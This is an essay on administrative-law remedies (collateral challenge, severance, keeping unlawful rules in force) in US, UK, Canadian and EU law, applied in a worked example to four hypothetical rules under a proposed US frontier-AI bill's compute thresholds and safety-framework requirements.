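When the government tries to enforce a rule, a defendant may argue that it is invalid, so time limits do not always protect it. Peter Boddington, the smoker on the Brighton train, could do this although he had never challenged the by-law himself. An English court had held in 1993 that a criminal defendant could attack what a by-law said but not how the authority had made it, but the House of Lords rejected that distinction in *Boddington*. Most people first hear of a by-law when they are prosecuted for breaking it, and it would be unfair to convict them under an invalid rule.

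The defence has limits. If an order names one person and the act lets that person appeal, Parliament may have meant the appeal to be the only chance to dispute the order. A magistrate's ruling also binds only the parties, so a rule can be held invalid in one town and still be enforced in the next.

American law is broadly similar. Nova Scotia raised its objections to the fish rule when the government sued to enforce it. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that a party to an enforcement case can dispute an agency's reading of a statute unless Congress has provided otherwise. The July FRONTIER bill bars anyone from contesting the validity of a final emergency order in a penalty case, but it has no such clause for regulations.

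A developer accused of breaking the framework rules might not need this defence. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, frameworks must meet the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary sets under section 3. But the bill's penalties of up to $1 million a day are for violating section 4, which lists its own requirements and does not mention the Under Secretary's rules. A developer that met section 4 but ignored an extra requirement in the regulations would argue that no penalty applied.

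### Removing all or part of a rule

American courts usually "vacate" an unlawful rule, which cancels it for everyone. Some judges think courts should protect only the person who sued. The Supreme Court left that question open in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), when it stopped lower courts from issuing nationwide injunctions against government policies.

A court can sometimes remove only the unlawful part of a rule. The leading British case, *DPP v Hutchinson* (1990), arose from protests against nuclear missiles at Greenham Common, an air base in Berkshire. The government could make by-laws for the base, but not ones that interfered with local people's rights over the common, such as grazing animals there. Its by-law banned everyone from entering without permission. Jean Hutchinson and Georgina Smith, two protesters, had no such rights, but argued that the whole by-law was invalid because it ignored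 the rights of those who did.

The challengers won in the House of Lords, which held that a judge should first ask whether the invalid words can be crossed out. If they cannot, the judge may still uphold the by-law for the cases the power covers, but only if this leaves its purpose and effect essentially unchanged. A by-law that allowed dozens of local people onto a nuclear base would have been a completely different security measure, so the whole by-law was invalid.

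A court can easily sever part of an AI rule if the parts are independent. Suppose a regulator sets one threshold for general models and a lower one for biological models, but the act covers only general models. A court can delete the second threshold and leave the first. However, if a rule has a single unlawful threshold of 10^24 operations, the court cannot change it to 10^26, because choosing the new number is the regulator's job. A regulator can help by stating in the rule which parts it would keep if a court removed the others.

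### Keeping an unlawful rule in force

A court can also find a rule unlawful but leave it in place while the regulator corrects it. American judges call this remand without vacatur. Under *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), they consider how serious the fault is, how likely the agency is to correct it, and how much disruption cancelling the rule would cause.

The main danger is that a temporary arrangement lasts for years. In July 2008 a federal appeals court cancelled an EPA rule on air pollution that drifted between states, because the rule did not do what the statute required. In December the court reversed course and kept the rule in force, since a flawed rule protected people's health better than none. It set no deadline for replacing the rule. After further litigation over the replacement, the unlawful rule stayed in use until the end of 2014.

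The EU courts can preserve the effects of a rule they annul. The Court of Justice did this in 2012 with the rules on sea patrols, which remained in force until the EU replaced them about twenty months later. In the 2016 case on transport funding, it gave the Commission no more than six months to replace the annulled rule. The effects of the vacuum-cleaner labelling rules that Dyson challenged were not preserved, so buyers lost all the information on the labels, including the parts nobody had criticised.

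British judges used to be reluctant to do anything similar. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers when it made orders freezing the assets of suspected terrorists. The Treasury asked for time to replace them, but the Court refused because a delay would have suggested that the orders were still law. Parliament passed an emergency act six days after the refusal. The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* now allows courts to delay a quashing order, and the rule being quashed counts as valid until the order takes effect. If the court makes the quashing order prospective, the rule remains valid for everything that happened before the order took effect.

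Prospective orders are hard to reconcile with *Boddington*. If a court treats an unlawful rule as valid for the past, someone fined under it may have no defence and no refund. This may be tolerable for a rule about the format of a report, but not for one whose breach can lead to prison.

### Which remedy suits a safety rule

A judge should first check whether cancelling the rule would leave a gap. If a regulator lowers a threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 and an American court cancels the change, the old threshold normally returns. Cancelling the first rule made under a new act is more likely to leave a gap, because there is no earlier rule to return to.

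Under the July FRONTIER bill, the gap left by a court's decision to cancel rules would depend on which rules it cancelled. Without the rules on safety frameworks, large developers would still have to publish a framework that met section 4. Without the licensing rules, outside assessments could stop, because only licensed organisations may carry them out. Those organisations are immune from most lawsuits over an assessment if they held a licence when they made it, so a judgment that threw doubt on old licences could expose them to claims. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but could not use one to replace routine checks.

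For a rule like that, the best remedy is usually to remove any severable part and keep the rest in force for a fixed period, perhaps six months. This is easiest to justify when the fault was a missing explanation or a consultation that was too short, since the regulator may well be able to make the same rule again. It is harder to justify if the regulator had no power to make the rule, because the court would be keeping in force something the legislature never authorised. The court should then allow only enough time for the legislature to decide whether to authorise it.

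There are strong reasons not to leave an unlawful rule in force routinely. Developers would have to keep paying to comply with it, and some might abandon a model they had every right to release. A regulator that expects to keep its rule even if it loses in court has less reason to consult properly. Few companies will pay for a long case if winning would leave the rule in place. In *Moseley* the Supreme Court only declared the consultation unlawful. It thought a fresh consultation would be disproportionate because Haringey's scheme had already run for so long.

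A court can reduce these drawbacks by setting a deadline and ordering that the rule end automatically if the regulator misses it. It can also exempt the successful challenger from the rule where that is safe, and let defendants dispute penalties for conduct before the judgment. The regulator should have to ask for the extra time and produce evidence of the harm a gap would cause, since almost any rule about AI can be described as a safety rule.

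## A worked example of four rules under one AI bill

Suppose Congress had passed the July 2026 FRONTIER Act unchanged and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security had then used section 3 to make four rules.

| Rule | What it does | Power the Under Secretary relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Raises the compute threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations | Section 3(f), on thresholds |
| B | Lowers the threshold to 10^25 operations | Section 3(f) |
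| C | Requires every safety framework to forbid the release of any model that scores above 70% on the Pathogen Assistance Test, an invented benchmark | Section 3(b), on minimum requirements for frameworks |
| D | Requires every framework to follow a private body's standard for securing model weights, "as amended from time to time" | Section 3(b) |

The Under Secretary publishes each proposal with its evidence and answers the comments, so procedure matters only where the rule itself creates a problem. In the comparisons, the same clause appears in a British, Canadian or EU statute, and a minister or the European Commission takes the Under Secretary's place.

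A challenge in an American court to Congress's delegation would probably fail. Section 3 limits the rules to five subjects, and the bill defines catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage, which is more precise than the word "sufficient" in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Rules C and D are open to narrower versions of the same objection.

### Rule A: raising the threshold

Rule A is within the power, since 3 × 10^26 is an increase. Section 3(f) sets no ceiling, so if "increase" were the only limit, an official could raise the threshold until it covered no model. The criteria prevent that by requiring the threshold to still cover the models that present catastrophic risk.

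It is harder to say whether the rule is reasonable. Algorithmic efficiency, one of the factors the Under Secretary must consider, is usually a reason to lower the threshold. If each year developers need only a third as much compute as the year before for the same result, then a year after the Act passes, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations achieves what would have taken 9 × 10^26 when it passed. Rule A therefore triples the number in the Act but raises the threshold by much more in terms of capability.

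The Under Secretary can still defend it, because the criterion is risk rather than capability. If DNA suppliers have started to screen their orders properly, a model that can design a pathogen is less dangerous than it was. Suppose officials also test all twenty existing models trained with between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations, and none gives serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack. This is good evidence about those twenty models but weaker evidence about later ones. Even if later models resemble them, twenty clean results are consistent, at the 95% level, with about one model in seven being dangerous. As in *Baltimore Gas*, the regulator should admit the uncertainty and explain why it is acceptable.

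The Under Secretary could not justify Rule A by pointing to emergency orders. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce can use those orders only against frontier models, so they could not be used against any model that Rule A removes from the definition. States could not impose new duties on those models either, because the bill's bar on such duties isn't limited to frontier models. If the Under Secretary discussed only the cost of writing safety reports and ignored these effects, a court following *State Farm* could well strike down the rule.

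Someone would have to challenge Rule A in court. The developers it relieves would have no reason to sue, and a safety group may lack standing. The most likely challenger is a competitor above the new threshold, since American courts often accept that relaxing the rules for a company's rivals harms the company.

A British court would uphold Rule A unless the minister had ignored one of the listed factors or reached an absurd result. A Canadian court would ask whether the minister could reasonably have thought that the increase met the criteria, and could infer the minister's reasoning from an impact statement. EU judges would require reasons and look for a manifest error, such as a calculation that left out algorithmic efficiency.

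### Rule B: lowering the threshold

A regulator would want Rule B because a fixed threshold covers less each year. If a capability takes C operations when the Act passes, and the amount falls by a factor of f each year, then after t years the same capability takes C ÷ f^t. With C at 10^26 and f at 3, the figures are:

| Years after the Act passes | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
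| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 |

By the first two-yearly review, a developer could match the original frontier models with about a ninth of the compute, and the Act would not apply to the new model. A threshold of 10^25 would just cover it.

The factor of three is illustrative, but it is close to a published estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, 10^26 would fall to about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years. The margin of error on the halving time, from five to 14 months, puts the result between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. Because the data stop in 2023, the current rate may be quite different, and the Under Secretary would need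 a newer figure.

Rule B would also be less burdensome than it sounds. A small company that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. It would need a safety framework only if its revenue exceeded $50 million and it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Most of the extra work would fall on large developers, whose frameworks would have to cover more of their models.

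The new threshold would still be crude. It would catch some older models that used a lot of compute inefficiently and are no more dangerous than before, and it would miss some dangerous ones. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that training thresholds may overlook models that gain much of their ability from "reasoning", which uses compute while the model is answering. The bill does not count that compute.

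Rule B fails however good the evidence is, because section 3(f) allows only increases. The Under Secretary could cite the duty to "set each threshold" at the best level, but that duty only governs how to use the power to increase. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan and the LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* both describe section 3(f) as a power to raise the thresholds. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a regulatory definition generally cannot override a statutory one.

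The Under Secretary might try to get around this by using the framework rules to make large developers include models above 10^25 operations. That would probably fail too. Section 4 requires a framework to apply to each "frontier model", and the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, so a rule about smaller models would in effect be the same as Rule B.

The result would be the same in Britain, Canada and the EU. British judges read Henry VIII powers narrowly when their scope is in doubt, but this power clearly covers only increases. A Canadian court would presume the rule valid, but no reasonable reading of "increase" includes a decrease. EU judges would annul the rule for exceeding the power, without reviewing the Commission's technical judgement. The EU's actual AI Act avoids the problem because the Commission may raise or lower the Act's threshold.

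### Rule C: a maximum score

The Under Secretary's case for Rule C starts with section 4. A large developer's framework must cover how it identifies the risk thresholds it uses, how it assesses each model against them, and how it reviews the results to decide "whether to deploy such model". The developer must comply with its own framework. Section 3(b) allows minimum requirements for frameworks, and these would achieve little if they could not affect the thresholds. Otherwise, a developer could promise to withhold only models that score 100% and still release every model it makes. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), about an earlier draft, described a power to make rules setting "minimum quality standards", which suggests that officials could judge whether a framework was good enough.

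The developer would point out that the same document's answer about the draft's safety requirements listed transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, but no limit on releasing models. The bill's wording supports the developer more strongly. A framework must include "information relating to how such developer" manages risk, and the thresholds are those "utilized by such developer", so the choice seems to be the company's. Policy Gradients, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, interprets the bill this way. It says auditors check whether large developers follow the framework they chose, and only the very large ones face an outside judgement on whether their safety practices are adequate.

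A maximum score can also conflict with that outside judgement. Under section 2, the verification organisations must ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model scores 75%, but it is very useful for vaccine research and its safeguards almost always work. It could pass the section 2 test, yet Rule C would forbid its release.

The developer's strongest argument comes from section 8, which gives the Secretary of Commerce, rather than the Under Secretary, the power to suspend a model. To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order there. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding. It would be strange for Congress to attach these conditions to an order against one model but let a more junior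 official indefinitely ban every model above a certain score.

Section 8 also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could reply that Rule C deals with catastrophic risks that are not yet imminent. This is a fair reading, but the bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", so if the record shows that releasing a high-scoring model would be dangerous immediately, Rule C starts to look like a restriction that only a section 8 order can impose. If the danger is more remote, a complete ban is harder to justify.

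An American court would probably strike down Rule C as beyond the Under Secretary's power. Even a judge who thought "minimum requirements" gave the Under Secretary some discretion could limit that discretion to the contents of a document, and the major questions doctrine would raise further doubts about a rule that keeps products off the market. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have expressly made deployment conditional on compliance. Because the bill never passed, it is weak evidence of what another statute means, but it does show that Congress could have clearly granted the power in a sentence.

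If the court did find the power, the Under Secretary would need a much better record than for Rule A. Besides the usual checks on a benchmark, such as looking for leaked questions, it should contain:

- evidence that the score predicts real help, such as a trial with volunteers in which seven of the eight models scoring above 70% helped substantially, compared with one of the twelve below it
- results with each model's safeguards on and off, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the safeguards in place, while one that publishes the weights cannot
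- a reason for choosing 70%, and a way to deal with close results
- an estimate of the benefits the public would lose, since the bill weighs benefits against risks
- an explanation of why a milder rule would not work

The ban would stop one harmless model and miss one dangerous one. A court could accept that, but probably wouldn't if the regulator had never considered letting a developer with good safeguards apply for an exemption.

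The Under Secretary could lawfully achieve part of the aim with a rule requiring each framework to name a test, state the score at which the developer would withhold a model, and give reasons for both. A developer that chose an absurdly high score would have to defend it in public, and a very large developer would also have to defend it to its verification organisation.

A British court would probably strike down Rule C as well. It would start from the natural meaning of a requirement for a framework, and the Act's general aim of safety could not broaden that meaning. Rule C has its best chance in Canada, where the minister needs only a reasonable reading of the clause and could rely on the words "whether to deploy". But section 8 leaves little room for such a reading, and I expect the developer would win there too, though more narrowly. In the EU, a delegated act that supplements a law must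 comply with the rest of that law, including section 8. The Commission would also have to explain why deciding which models people may use was a non-essential element.

### Rule D: a standard that changes by itself

Section 4 requires a framework to cover the security of nonpublic model weights and the use of widely accepted industry methods, so the Under Secretary could probably require developers to follow the current edition of a well-established security standard. A developer could object that section 4 only requires developers to describe how they use such methods and makes none of them compulsory. This objection is weaker than it was against Rule C, because a security standard does not stop anyone from releasing a model.

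The problem with Rule D is the phrase "as amended from time to time." Suppose the current edition requires two employees to approve any access to the weights, and next year's edition requires special hardware that costs $200 million. Developers would have to buy the hardware as soon as the private body's committee approved the new edition, even though Section 3(a) requires notice and comment for every regulation and the federal rules on incorporation by reference limit an agency to the edition it has adopted. A developer could also object on constitutional grounds, since no public official would have a chance to reject or change the new edition.

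A court could solve this by deleting the six words. The rest of Rule D would still make sense, and developers would have to follow the edition that went through notice and comment. The Under Secretary must review the framework rules every year and could propose any new edition then.

The bill also has a more flexible way to keep up with new methods. Fathom, which supports the bill, praised it because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". An organisation applying for a verification licence must explain how it will keep its methods current, and it can lose the licence if technology makes them obsolete. But only very large developers have to hire these organisations, so these licence conditions would not update the security rules for everyone else.

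Canada is the exception. Its federal regulators can generally adopt later changes too, so a court there would probably uphold the whole of Rule D. A British court would probably want the act to expressly authorise a private body to change the law in this way. In the EU, the Commission would have to approve each edition itself to stay within the limits in *Meroni*.

### Redrafting the clause

Congress could settle Rules B and C in advance with a few more sentences. A version that clearly allowed both might read:

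> (1) The Under Secretary may by regulation raise or lower the compute threshold for frontier models, but not below 10^24 operations. Before lowering it, the Under Secretary must find, on published evidence, that models below the current threshold present catastrophic risk.
>
> (2) Regulations on safety frameworks may prohibit a large frontier developer from deploying a frontier model that exceeds a specified score on a specified test. The Under Secretary must first find that the score is a reliable sign of catastrophic risk and that a less restrictive rule would not be adequate.
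>
> (3) The Under Secretary must exempt a model from a prohibition under paragraph (2) if its developer shows that its safeguards make the risk acceptable.
>
> (4) Section 8 does not limit regulations under paragraph (2). Breaking those regulations violates section 4.

Paragraph (1) gives small developers a floor they can plan around. If compute needs fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would reach the floor after just over four years, and Congress would then have to reconsider the floor. Paragraph (4) addresses the exclusivity of emergency orders and a gap in the July text, whose penalties may not cover breaches of the Under Secretary's rules.

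A version that clearly barred both would be shorter:

> (1) The Under Secretary may by regulation raise the compute threshold for frontier models, and may reverse all or part of an earlier increase, but may not set the threshold below 10^26 operations.
>
> (2) Regulations on safety frameworks may require a developer to test a model, publish the results and explain its decisions. They may not prohibit, delay or set conditions on the development, deployment or internal use of any model, except for the time a required test takes.

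The second half of paragraph (1) lets the Under Secretary correct an increase that went too far, a power the July text leaves in doubt. Without the exception for testing time in paragraph (2), a developer could argue that any compulsory test before release was an unlawful delay.

A legislature can also bar a rule by leaving out the power to make it. An analysis by California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the changes that narrowed SB 53 to meet opposition, including the removal of the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition. An official who later claimed an implied power to adjust the definition would have to explain why the legislature had deleted the express one. Omission is a less reliable bar in the FRONTIER Act, where the Under Secretary could still argue that "at a minimum" allows a maximum score.

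Congress could allow B and bar C, which would let officials keep the Act's coverage up to date while leaving release decisions to developers and the Secretary's emergency orders. Some members of Congress want to go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government.

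If the act clearly permitted Rule C, developers would still sue, but over whether the score was a "reliable sign" of danger, which is a better question for a court than whether the regulator had the power to make the rule. The permissive version would need more work in the EU, where the legislature would probably have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable and leave the Commission to choose the test and score that best reflect that decision.
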